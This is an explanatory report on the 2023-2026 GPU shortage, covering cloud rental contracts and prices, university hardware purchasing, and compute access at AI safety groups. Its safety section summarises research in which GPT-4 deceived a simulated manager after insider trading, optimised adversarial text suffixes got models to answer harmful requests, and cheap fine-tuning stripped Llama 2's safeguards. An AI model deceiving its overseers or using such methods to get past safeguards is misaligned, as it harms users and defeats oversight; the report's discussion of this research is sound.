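Customers who got past the waitlist could usually rent GPUs only in certain quantities. Lambda's on-demand service offered a single H100 or a server with eight. According to a page from Lambda, the next size up was a cluster of at least 64 H100s joined by InfiniBand, at $1.89 per GPU-hour. A group that needed 16 linked GPUs to retrain a 70-billion-parameter model would have had to pay for 64. In July 2024, Lambda began renting clusters of 16 linked H100s for as little as two weeks.

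The length of the contract usually mattered more than the number of GPUs. Renting 64 H100s for three years at $1.89 per GPU per hour costs about $3.2 million. By April 2024, Lambda was selling reserved capacity for one, two or three years, according to its page *The fastest access to enterprise-grade cloud GPUs*. CoreWeave's contracts typically ran for two to five years on a "take-or-pay" basis, according to CRN, so customers paid for GPUs even when they were idle. CoreWeave (2026) later described a "binary choice" between reserved and on-demand capacity when it announced an alternative to both.

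The typical customer was much larger than a research group. Pascal's contacts told him that most companies with hundreds or thousands of H100s at the specialist clouds had signed three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million. At Lambda's price, $10 million would rent about 200 GPUs for three years, and $50 million would rent about 1,000.

Buyers usually had to pay part of the contract price before they could start. According to SemiAnalysis, the prepayment was typically 25 per cent for contracts of three months or longer. Lambda let customers prepay any share, from nothing to the full amount, and linked the hourly price to that share, so a customer who couldn't pay in advance presumably paid more in total.

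Less is known about large contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cloud companies negotiate the prices of these contracts with each customer and rarely post them online, which made it hard for a newcomer to tell whether a quote was fair. An anonymous buyer told Pascal that Oracle had asked for close to $4 an hour for an 80 GB A100, nearly twice what Google quoted for the same hardware and commitment.

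Long contracts helped cloud companies finance their GPUs. These companies borrow heavily to buy the chips, and lenders want to know who will pay for them. SemiAnalysis explains that a long contract lets a specialist cloud arrange a loan of the same length and removes most of the risk that rental prices will fall before it has repaid the debt. A few big customers also take less sales work than dozens of small ones. In return, providers accepted lower prices. SemiAnalysis' index of H100 rental prices averaged $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, roughly twice the price of a one-year contract. A GPU rented at the index price would have earned more than one on contract if customers used it for at least half of the time, which would have been easy to achieve during a shortage.

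CoreWeave shows how closely loans are tied to customer contracts. Its debt had reached about $35.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Glenn Lockwood, who lists several loans secured on GPUs that CoreWeave had bought for a particular contract. One of them, for $2.6 billion, was secured on GPUs for OpenAI. A customer who rents eight GPUs for a few days gives a lender little basis for a loan.

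### What H100s cost from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis has tracked the market since 2023. Its table gives three kinds of price, in dollars per GPU-hour:

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| January–March 2024 | 5.78 | – | 2.50–3.10 |
| April–June 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
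| July–September 2024 | 4.44 | 3.45 | 2.15–2.45 |
| October–December 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| January–March 2025 | 3.60 | 2.70–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| August 2025 | 2.90 | 2.00–3.00 | 1.50–2.00 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
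| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The ranges leave out the lowest and highest quarters of prices, and the contract prices assume the customer pays 25 per cent in advance.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the index as a weighted average of rental prices at hyperscalers, specialist clouds, marketplaces and resellers, in which hyperscalers count for more. For the H100, it also includes survey data on contracts. The $6.62 figure is therefore not an hourly price that any particular company charged, and the table has no separate on-demand price before the spring of 2024. CoreWeave's listed hourly price was $4.25 and Lambda's was at most $2.40, so the hyperscalers were probably the main reason the average was so high.

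Between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, the index fell by 57 per cent, while the middle of the one-year price range fell by 43 per cent, from about $2.98 to $1.70. At the height of the shortage, the index was 2.2 times the one-year price, but this premium for flexibility shrank as supply caught up.

When GPUs ran short again in 2026, the one-year price rose sharply, whereas in 2023 it had stayed level. The index barely moved, staying at about $2.80 in February and March as on-demand H100s sold out. It is a poor guide to whether a small customer can rent GPUs, and the same is probably true of any average based largely on posted prices.

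In hindsight, the long contracts of 2023 were a good deal for customers who could use them. A company that signed a one-year contract in the third quarter of 2023 and renewed at the market price in 2024 and 2025 would have paid about $2.35 an hour on average. Lambda's price for a large reservation was $1.89, a fifth less. The comparison is rough because it uses one company's best price and a market average, but it suggests that long commitments excluded small users without being especially bad value for large ones.

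The most recent reports differ on GPU rental prices. On 30 November, Phillips (2026) wrote in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rental prices had risen over the year, while the prices AI companies charge for using their models had dropped sharply. At about the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus over the previous few weeks. The two reports can both be right if rental prices rose for most of 2026 and began to fall in the autumn.

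### The case of 64 GPUs for six hours

Eric Jonas left a job teaching computer science at the University of Chicago in June 2023 to found a drug-discovery company. He had already found it frustrating to get GPUs for university research, and he was shocked that a startup had just as much trouble. He told the New York Times that he needed only 64 GPUs for six hours at a time, but that there was "literally no capacity."

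One session of that size uses 384 GPU-hours. It would cost about $2,500 at SemiAnalysis' index price of $6.62 per GPU-hour, or about $1,600 at CoreWeave's listed hourly price. A company raising money from investors could afford either amount.

Reserving the same GPUs for a year means paying for 560,640 GPU-hours, which would cost between $1.49 million and $1.85 million at the one-year prices of late 2023. A 25 per cent prepayment would be $370,000 to $460,000, enough to buy weekly sessions at the index price for about three years.

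If Jonas had run one session a week, he would have used 19,968 GPU-hours, less than 4 per cent of what he had reserved. He would have paid $74 to $93 for each GPU-hour he used. He would have needed to run 11 to 14 sessions a week for the reservation to be cheaper than the index price.

Lambda's smallest cluster had exactly the 64 GPUs Jonas needed, but he needed them for only six hours. To rent them to him by the hour, a provider would have needed eight nodes free at the same time, all on the same fast network if his program had to exchange data between them. A week has 28 six-hour slots, so 28 customers like Jonas could have shared one cluster, but somebody would have had to sign the year's contract first and then find the other 27. Two entrepreneurs in San Francisco were trying something close to this in the summer of 2023.

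Jonas may have had more room to adapt than this suggests. The newspaper doesn't say which GPUs he wanted or whether they had to work together. If each of his jobs fitted on one eight-GPU server and he could wait two days for results instead of six hours, he could have got the same 384 GPU-hours from one server instead of eight. A single server is much easier to find.

He considered alternatives including older chips, his own data centre and a friend's Bitcoin-mining computer, but decided the computer would create more work because its chips were not set up for AI. He ended up asking for favours from friends at equipment companies and trading firms who might have GPUs to spare, an option that depends on having such contacts.

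His order would also have been hard to fill in 2026. SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s early that year, and half of the providers it asked had sold out. Most providers said that none of their GPUs of that generation were coming off contract.

### What small customers could still rent

People who could work with one GPU, or with an older model, had a much easier time finding capacity. In Goode's data from around the end of 2023, single A100s were available 99 per cent of the time at Oblivus and 98 per cent at Paperspace, two smaller clouds that charged more than their competitors. Datacrunch, Vultr and Runpod had a reasonable supply at between $2.20 and $2.60 an hour. At $2.60, a week on one A100 cost about $440. Single A100s were mainly hard to get at Lambda, which had the lowest price, and researchers could get one elsewhere by paying more.

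Shadeform makes its money by finding GPUs at these smaller clouds, so it had reason to present them favourably. Its figures cover only a few months near the end of the acute shortage, and conditions may have been worse in August. Goode adds that the smaller providers operated in fewer places and that their data centres and networks might be lower quality, though customers at the time cared mostly about getting a chip at all. He found a similar pattern for servers with eight A100s, except at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where demand from large companies and the clouds' own staff was high.

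A separate test found that most types of AI hardware were widely available even at Amazon, except the H100. For *Cloud Accelerators Are Abundant; Just One GPU is in Scarce Supply*, TechInsights checked every hour for a week which machines with AI chips customers could start in each of Amazon's regions. It advised customers who wanted an H100 to reserve it in advance. The test is better evidence than a customer's complaint because it measured availability directly. But a week is short, and Amazon's range includes small GPUs and its own AI chips as well as A100s, so the overall result doesn't show that eight-GPU A100 servers were easy to get. Goode's data suggest that the hyperscalers were short of those servers.

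Buyers' advice from the period also differed for small and large orders. *FluidStack vs Lambda Labs vs Runpod vs Tensordock*, an undated comparison of four smaller clouds, recommends FluidStack or Runpod for a few A100s and FluidStack or Lambda for one H100, though it warns that Lambda's availability was poor. For large numbers of either chip, it suggests contacting up to nine companies and adds that "Capacity is low." It recommends Tensordock for cheap rentals of gaming cards and of the A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory.

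Even the cheaper cards could support some safety research. Redwood's injury classifiers would have fitted on any of them, and QLoRA made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single rented A6000. Full retraining still required linked nodes of A100s or H100s, which were the hardware a small customer was least likely to be able to rent for a few days.

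## What the shortage did to university laboratories

Most academic AI researchers had no budget for renting GPUs, so the waitlists at cloud companies did not affect them directly. They worked on machines their universities had already bought, which kept running through 2023. The shortage mattered when a laboratory needed more machines, because universities buy hardware slowly even when it is plentiful.

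### How universities buy GPUs

Professors usually buy their laboratories' GPUs with research grants, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*. Departments and universities run larger shared clusters, typically with a few hundred data-centre GPUs. A professor prices the hardware when applying for the grant, often many months before the money arrives, and the grant runs for several years.

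Higher prices hurt these budgets less than one might expect. AIwire (2023) reported an average H100 price of $30,000 in August 2023. Khandelwal and colleagues found the same price in September 2024, when an A100 cost $19,000. A laboratory could therefore have bought five H100s for the price of eight A100s. The five H100s would have been at least as fast for most work, but they would have had 400 GB of memory in total instead of 640 GB, a real loss for a laboratory that wanted to train larger models.

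The wait for hardware was a bigger problem. TechPowerUp (2024) reported that lead times of 36 to 52 weeks had become normal for H100 servers in 2023. A professor who ordered one at the start of a three-year grant would have spent a quarter to a third of the grant period waiting for it.

Procurement rules could add to the delay. American universities spending federal money generally had to hold a formal competition for purchases above $250,000, which is almost exactly what Khandelwal and colleagues estimated for a server with eight H100s. In 2023 suppliers had more orders than they could fill, so they had less reason to compete, and a university that spent three months comparing bids joined the queue three months later than a startup that could sign at once. Allen and Taufer (2026) point out in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that researchers at universities with few administrators also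 handle more of their own grant paperwork.

Laboratories that could not add machines of their own had to rely on the shared cluster, where researchers submit jobs to a queue and software starts each job when enough GPUs are free. One researcher told Khandelwal and colleagues that waits could reach two or three days, and another said they were much longer near conference deadlines. Waiting would not have helped with the largest jobs for the 41 per cent of respondents whose cluster could not run one job across several nodes.

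Demand for these clusters was probably growing fast. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Llama 2) rose from 2 per cent of accepted papers at eight leading AI conferences in 2022 to 10 per cent in 2023 and 35 per cent in 2024. A university that had sized its cluster for the research of 2021 now had many more people wanting its best GPUs, and new GPUs took most of a year to arrive.

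Renting cloud GPUs could in principle have filled the gap. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes the cloud as attractive for researchers who need a lot of compute for a short time. But in April 2023 an engineer at the investment firm Root Ventures said it was "literally not possible to get access" to GPU servers at the major clouds without an existing contract or prepayment, IT Brew reported.

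Long contracts and advance payments were hard to cover with grant money. US federal rules generally allow a grant to pay only for costs incurred during its term, so a professor with 18 months of funding left could not sign a three-year contract unless the university took on the risk. Many universities also charge overhead on cloud rental but not on equipment. At an overhead rate of 50 per cent, $100,000 of rental uses up $150,000 of a grant, while a $100,000 server uses up only its price. Reserving eight H100s for a year at the contract prices of late 2023 would have cost $186,000 to $231,000 before overhead, with about a quarter due in advance. Buying the server would have cost little more.

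Nobody seems to have counted how many university orders arrived late in 2023, or how many cloud contracts universities declined to sign. The lead times and the rules make such cases very likely, but we can't tell from them how much research was held up.

### What the studies of academic compute measured

The best-known studies mostly describe a gap between universities and industry that predates the shortage. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In a separate sample of 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. The study came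 out in January 2024, but its data end in 2022, before the shortage.

Academics were complaining about a lack of compute before ChatGPT. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 312 language processing researchers in July 2021, about three-quarters of them academics. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they could use, 62 per cent had fewer than eight. Over the previous year, a lack of compute had prevented 57 per cent of respondents from running an experiment that was important to a project.

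*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers in the United States, conducted mainly in June 2022, with 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked in universities. Some 52 per cent said they would first hire researchers or engineers if their project's budget doubled, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Still, 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years for lack of compute. Academics were also more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

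Khandelwal and colleagues ran their survey in April 2024, soon after lead times had fallen. The 50 respondents came from 35 institutions in several countries, and about 60 per cent were doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their clusters at three out of five or lower. A rating of three meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted.

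Only 10 per cent of respondents had access to H100s, two years after Nvidia launched them. This result is the most likely to reflect the shortage, although the price of an H100 could also explain it. The other results resemble the situation in 2021. The questionnaire had no questions about late orders or changes in access since 2022, so its results can't separate the effect of the shortage from the gap in access that existed before it.

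Many academics underestimated what they could train on four GPUs. Pythia's developers trained its one-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s could repeat the run in 41 days with default settings, or in 18 days with software that uses memory more efficiently. A laboratory with time to tune its code could therefore make up for some of its missing hardware.

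Of these studies, only the one by Hao and colleagues has data that span the shortage. They collected 5,889 accepted papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, and in each year most projects used between one and eight. These figures are weak evidence that the shortage did little harm, because only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46 per cent of authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported.

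Selection bias is a more serious problem, because experiments that laboratories gave up in 2023 for lack of GPUs usually produced no paper to count. Four GPUs could also support less research in 2024 than in 2022, because many of the models that people wanted to study were larger.

Researchers may have responded by changing what they studied. Participants in the workshop behind *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* said academics tended to choose projects their existing machines could handle. In the sample of Hao and colleagues, 49 per cent of papers studied the use of finished models and only 13 per cent studied training models from scratch. Besiroglu and colleagues had already seen academics turning to models that companies had trained and released, so the shortage may have strengthened this habit but did not start it.

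Newer figures are scarce. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer still relied on the April 2024 survey to describe academics' access to GPUs.

### Harvard, Stanford and everyone else

Some universities bought large numbers of H100s despite the shortage. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, started its cluster with 144 A100s and added 384 H100s in autumn 2023. The institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* dates the A100s to spring 2023, but Martinez and Mezitis's report in the student newspaper, *Harvard’s Kempner Institute Expands Academic Computing Cluster, Adds Nearly 400 GPUs*, dates them to spring 2022.

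At $30,000 each, the H100s would have cost about $11.5 million, without servers or networking. The institute had unusual resources. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan had founded it with a gift of $500 million, and it had space in a data centre that the Boston-area universities share, which helped when Nvidia was refusing to ship GPUs to customers with nowhere to put them. Either Harvard ordered the chips between late 2022 and early 2023 and waited the usual 36 to 52 weeks, or it ordered later and got them faster than most buyers did.

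Few universities could have spent as much. Allen and Taufer compared spending on computing research at 146 leading research universities in the 2024 financial year. The median was $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal programme to build up research capacity, and $14.9 million in the others. Harvard's H100s would have taken up nearly two years of computing research spending at a typical university in the qualifying states.

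Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) opened a much smaller cluster, with 40 H100s, in autumn 2024. According to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*, researchers need an approved project proposal to use it, and the main queue limits each person to 8 GPUs at once and each team to 16. That queue has 32 GPUs, so two teams can fill it. Sixteen GPUs are about the minimum for retraining every parameter of a 70-billion-parameter model. A job can run for at most three days before someone has to restart it.

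The HAI cluster was only part of what Stanford had. ITPro Today's *Silicon Valley pricing academics out AI research* says that the university's language-processing group had 68 GPUs for all of its work. TheWrap's *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They’re Fighting To Change That* gives 300 for Stanford as a whole. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI*, list large purchases by two other American universities, and Khandelwal and colleagues heard from a professor at a college with no cluster at all:

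| Institution | GPUs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kempner Institute, Harvard | 384 H100s, added to 144 A100s | Autumn 2023 |
| University of Texas at Austin | 600 H100s | Announced in 2024 |
| Princeton University | 300 H100s | Announced in 2024 |
| Stanford HAI | 40 H100s | Autumn 2024 |
| An American liberal arts college | 4 RTX 3090s in a desktop computer | April 2024 |

Differences like these existed before the shortage. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and elite universities had increased their presence at the main AI conferences since 2012. It also found that unequal access to compute was widening the gap between large companies and less prestigious universities.

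The shortage probably widened the gap between richer and poorer universities for a year or so. A buyer who can commit millions of dollars early loses least from a long queue, and Harvard had its gift before ChatGPT came out. A poorer university that waited for a grant ordered later and received its GPUs later still. It also could not easily compensate by renting a few nodes for a month. This argument rests on how suppliers rationed chips and on a handful of purchases, since no study followed the same universities through 2023. Stanford's cluster is poor evidence for the argument because the cluster opened after lead times had fallen, and nothing suggests that the shortage delayed or shrank it.

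The differences kept growing after the shortage eased, which suggests that money was the more lasting cause. In March 2026, as GPUs were running short again, the Kempner Institute announced another 424 H200s and 192 workstation GPUs, bringing its total to 1,144. Its executive director, Elise Porter, said that most institutions "would have to stop all other work for months" to run one large project (John, 2026, *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*). Allen and Taufer cite a survey of American computing departments in which research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile in the most recent year but hardly changed at the 25th.

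### Whether universities lacked money or access

The shortage made little difference to most academics if they could not have afforded more GPUs anyway. Stanford HAI's leaders made a similar point when they told congressional staff that universities could not afford the chips, data centres and energy, according to TheWrap. The surveys give this view considerable support. Most academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget, and most researchers surveyed in 2021 had already gone without experiments they needed. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grant funding and 268 chose compute.

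Public computing was an alternative for some laboratories. From January 2024 it included a federal pilot shared among many projects. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the pilot's capacity at roughly 5,000 H100s. Some public machines had GPUs to spare. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found that the H100s on Delta, an academic supercomputer, were only about 20 per cent utilised in data up to May 2024, partly because they were new.

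List prices for GPUs did not move with availability. An H100 cost about $30,000 in both August 2023 and September 2024, while the wait for a server fell from most of a year to a few months. But getting GPUs promptly did become more expensive for researchers who could not get one of Lambda's cheap A100s and for people who, like Eric Jonas, needed many GPUs at once.

In late 2023, extra money would have quickly bought a laboratory some kinds of computing but not others. Smaller clouds had single A100s available for about $440 a week, so a laboratory that went without one lacked money or didn't know where to look. With $250,000, a laboratory could have ordered an eight-H100 server, but it might not have arrived until the second half of 2024. An afternoon on 64 linked GPUs should have cost a few thousand dollars, but hardly anyone would rent out that many for so short a time.

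Before, during and after the shortage, money limited most university laboratories more than the supply of GPUs did. The shortage did the most harm to the minority that had funding and needed new servers, or several linked nodes for a short time. Short-term access to linked nodes has remained a problem. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) reports that the most expensive cloud machines, including those with GPUs, are often unavailable from any cloud company at the scale that scientific simulations need.

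## What the shortage did to AI safety groups

Most safety nonprofits, unlike university laboratories, had no existing machines to fall back on. But much of the safety research of 2023 needed no A100s or H100s, and a good deal of the rest needed only one. The shortage could stop a project outright mainly when a group wanted to train or retrain a large model on several linked nodes.

### Which safety research needed scarce chips

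Theoretical research did not require GPUs, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's mathematical work and much of the Alignment Research Center's work could have continued even if none had been available.

Researchers needed few or no GPUs of their own to test commercial models, because they could send text to a model through a paid interface and the company's GPUs did the computing. Apollo Research (2024), a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, did its best-known early project this way. For the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 could strategically deceive its user under pressure. Playing a stock trader, the model acted on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. Researchers could still face a wait for access, because OpenAI kept developers on a waitlist for GPT-4's interface until July 2023.

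Researchers who want to examine or change a model's parameters need an open model and a GPU to run it on, because an interface returns only the model's replies. Andy Zou and colleagues, whose work is on the list of projects that used the Center for AI Safety's free cluster, found strings of text that made GPT-4 and other models answer harmful requests. They added random text to the end of a request, calculated which changes would make an open model more likely to comply, tried many of those changes, kept the best and repeated the process. The calculation requires the model's parameters, so they searched for the strings on open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, then tried them on GPT-4 through its interface. A 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 GB at two bytes per parameter, which leaves most of an 80 GB A100 free.

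Fine-tuning could require just as little compute. Pranav Gade and colleagues, who also used the cluster, spent a few hundred dollars to cut Meta's Llama 2's refusal rate for harmful instructions to below 1 per cent. In a follow-up, Simon Lermen and two of those colleagues removed the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter version with one GPU and less than $200. They trained only a small set of added parameters, much as QLoRA does. At the $2.60 an hour that some smaller clouds charged in late 2023, $200 would rent an A100 for about three days.

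Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, varied more in how much hardware it needed. EleutherAI developed a method called the Tuned Lens, which adds a small component at each layer of a language model to translate the layer's internal state into a guess at the next word. Researchers can then see how the model's prediction changes from layer to layer. The largest model in the study had 20 billion parameters, or 40 GB, so one A100 could run it. The same study on a 70-billion-parameter model would have needed at least two.

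Reinforcement learning on large models needed far more GPU memory. The usual method for training a chatbot to follow human preferences keeps up to four models in memory: the chatbot, an unchanged copy for comparison, a model that scores replies and a model that predicts the scores. The chatbot and the score predictor are being trained, so they need about 16 bytes per parameter, while the other two need 2 bytes. If all four have 7 billion parameters, they need about 252 GB, or four A100s. At 70 billion parameters, they need 2,520 GB, or 32 A100s in four linked nodes. These totals exclude activations, and smaller scoring models reduce them. CarperAI, a group that grew out of EleutherAI, released free software called trlX so that academic laboratories could use the method, but the laboratories still needed the hardware to run it.

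| Kind of research | Example | Hardware | Could a small group get it in late 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | None | Yes |
| Tests through a paid interface | Apollo's test of GPT-4 | OpenAI's | Yes |
| Small models | Redwood's injury classifiers | One GPU | Yes |
| Interpretability, 20 billion parameters | Tuned Lens | One 80 GB A100 | Usually |
| Light fine-tuning, 70 billion parameters | Removing Llama 2's safeguards | One GPU | Usually |
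| Reinforcement learning, 70 billion parameters | The method in trlX | About 32 linked A100s | Rarely |
| Training a new model | Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 256 linked A100s | Hardly ever |

For the last two kinds, the way cloud companies sold GPUs mattered more than the hourly price. Running two linked nodes for two weeks, enough to retrain the largest Llama 2 model, uses 5,376 GPU-hours. At $2.60 per GPU-hour, that is about $14,000, which a small grant could cover. But Lambda's smallest linked cluster was four times as large, and providers generally wanted long contracts.

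It is hard to say how many safety groups were in this position. Some evidence comes from MATS, a training programme in Berkeley that pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that a third of the final projects involved tests or demonstrations of model behaviour and a fifth involved interpretability. Projects like these often fit on one GPU or need only a paid API. But the newcomers may have chosen small experiments because they had two months to finish, and experienced researchers could have wanted larger ones.

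### What users of the free cluster reported

The best direct evidence comes from users of the Center for AI Safety's cluster, which opened in February 2023 and offered safety researchers free time on 256 A100s. According to the center's year-end newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023), the cluster had around 200 users by November, working on 63 projects, and had contributed to 32 papers. In the center's survey of users, 70 per cent of the laboratories that replied said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 per cent said it significantly sped up their research.

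These laboratories clearly valued the GPUs, but the survey is weak evidence about the shortage. The center asked only people who already had access, so the results exclude groups that found GPUs elsewhere or gave up. It did not publish the number of replies, and a 70–30 split could come from as few as ten laboratories. Respondents also had a reason to overstate their need, since they were reporting it to the owner of a free service. A project that was impossible "in its current scope" might still have gone ahead with a smaller model or fewer experiments.

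The survey also did not ask why the laboratories lacked GPUs, so those that could not afford to rent them and those that could not find any to rent would both have chosen the first answer. The center's own explanation was that running large models is "expensive and cumbersome". It opened the cluster about two months before reports that the big cloud providers were restricting access to GPUs, so it must have seen a need for free compute before the shortage became acute.

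The size of the cluster suggests that cost alone could explain most of the answers. In nine months, 256 GPUs can supply about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or roughly 27,000 for each of 63 projects if shared equally. At $2.20 to $2.60 an hour, each share would have cost between $59,000 and $69,000. This is an upper limit, because no cluster is busy all the time, and some projects must have used far more than others. But few doctoral students could have paid even a third of that.

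Not all of the 32 papers on the center's list were AI safety research that depended on scarce chips. One broadly assessed OpenAI's GPT models, which ran on the company's own hardware, and two studied how to detect malware and software vulnerabilities, which many people would not call AI safety research. The list does show that some established safety groups wanted more GPUs than they had. It includes a project by David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge and papers with authors from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, such as Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan.

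The Center for AI Safety's free compute cluster soon had more applicants than it could serve. At some point the center closed applications, and its form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, says that places were mainly for professors because capacity was limited. Demand for a free cluster would probably have exceeded capacity in a normal market too. But the restriction left students and independent researchers, who had the least money, dependent on the rental market.

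### What safety groups wrote at the time

The AI safety nonprofits whose accounts of 2023 are easiest to find wrote mostly about money and staff. If the shortage had seriously held up safety nonprofits, some of them would probably have complained about it.

FAR, a Berkeley nonprofit with 12 full-time staff, announced in *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) that it had set up its own computing cluster, codenamed flamingo, for its staff and partner organisations. This gave it the most reason of any group to mention a GPU shortage, but it did not say why it had set up the cluster. A group might do this because it could not rent GPUs, or because it had steady work and found that owning them was cheaper. FAR said it could not support more research because its researchers and engineers had limited time. It had enough money to add one or two technical staff comfortably over the next year, but would have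 liked to add up to five.

A comment from July 2023 makes it less likely that FAR was struggling to find GPUs. It appeared under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), a post by the independent safety researcher John Wentworth. The commenter, who wrote about FAR's finances as an insider, suggested ways for safety groups to save money, including negotiating harder with suppliers. The commenter said substantial discounts were "often possible" on expenses such as cloud compute. This is surprising because startups were joining waitlists that month. The commenter may have been thinking of long-standing accounts or discounts for charities, but someone who had just failed to rent a node is unlikely to have given this advice.

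The GPU shortage that EleutherAI said stopped its work came before the one in 2023. In its account of 2021, the group wrote that a global shortage had "halted our progress in its tracks" while CoreWeave was building the cluster for GPT-NeoX-20B. When EleutherAI announced the finished model, it blamed part of the year-long delay on months of late shipments. Getting the hardware for free therefore did not protect the group from supply delays. Once the machines were ready, the volunteers needed another two weeks to get the InfiniBand network working well.

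By early 2023 EleutherAI had a different problem: its "biggest blocker", it said, was that contributors were doing research on top of full-time jobs, which most of them could not keep up. It became a nonprofit institute, and more than twenty regular contributors began working on research full time. EleutherAI described this blocker before the shortage reached its worst, so we can't tell from its statement what happened later in the year. It was also better protected than most groups because its backers included, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, CoreWeave and Lambda, two companies that Nvidia was reportedly favouring.

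Researchers without such backers depended on people who had them. Nora Belrose, who led much of EleutherAI's interpretability research, said she "definitely couldn't have done" a lot of it without the group's compute and volunteers. A participant in the MATS summer programme credited a mentor with getting the team access to more models and to "lots of compute budget". Both comments suggest that a newcomer's access to GPUs depended heavily on contacts, as it did for Eric Jonas. It is unclear from either comment whether the obstacle was a lack of money or of machines.

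Apollo Research treated compute as an ordinary expense. When donors asked why it cost more per person than independent researchers, it listed compute alongside pensions, insurance, travel, visas and office space. Apollo would have needed its own GPUs because it was building an interpretability team as well as testing models through an interface.

### LAION's petition for a public supercomputer

The most public demand for more compute came from LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets for training AI models. In late March 2023 it started a petition for an international, publicly funded supercomputer with 100,000 of the latest AI chips. LAION based the proposal on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many European governments fund together. It argued that the supercomputer would let independent researchers build large open models and study their safety, which otherwise only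 a few companies could do. A week earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

The petition shows that open-source researchers felt shut out, but it is weak evidence about the shortage. It came two to three weeks before the first clear reports that cloud companies were restricting access, and its complaint was the gap between companies and everyone else. The timescale of what it proposed was also wrong for a shortage that lasted about a year. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would have cost $3 billion, not including a building or a network, and would have added almost a quarter to the demand that Clay Pascal estimated that summer. Governments would have had to wait behind buyers who had already paid.

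Some of LAION's members already had access to a public supercomputer. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, thanked LAION's Jenia Jitsev and Christoph Schuhmann, among others, when their joint project won a 2023 award from INCITE, a US government programme that gives researchers time on supercomputers. She wrote that academics and nonprofits often found it "very challenging" to get this much compute, but that things were "boding well" for open research. INCITE chooses its projects before the year begins, so she was probably describing a problem that predated the shortage.

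In a later talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Don't Panic! Empowering AI Research At Scale*, Biderman called it "deeply misguided" to think that academics and nonprofits could no longer do cutting-edge work on large models. She said institutions could still get the compute to train them, and that there was plenty of interesting research for people who did not want to train models. EleutherAI's record supports her, although few groups had its reputation or its connections to cloud companies.

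### Whether groups lacked chips, money or staff

Safety groups also suffered a funding shock at almost the same time. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were major donors to AI safety, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its charitable fund had given at least $20 million to AI safety projects that year. A group that ran fewer experiments in 2023 than it had planned could have lost compute because of the GPU shortage or FTX's collapse, and we cannot tell which from the date alone.

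Shortages of money, chips and skilled staff should have affected research groups differently. A loss of money would hurt theorists as well as experimenters, and salaries as well as computing budgets. There would be no reason for it to end when Nvidia's deliveries improved in early 2024. A lack of chips would hurt groups that had money and wanted linked nodes, and they would report waitlists and refused orders. If skilled staff were the problem, groups would have vacancies they could pay for but not fill, and perhaps GPUs that nobody had time to use.

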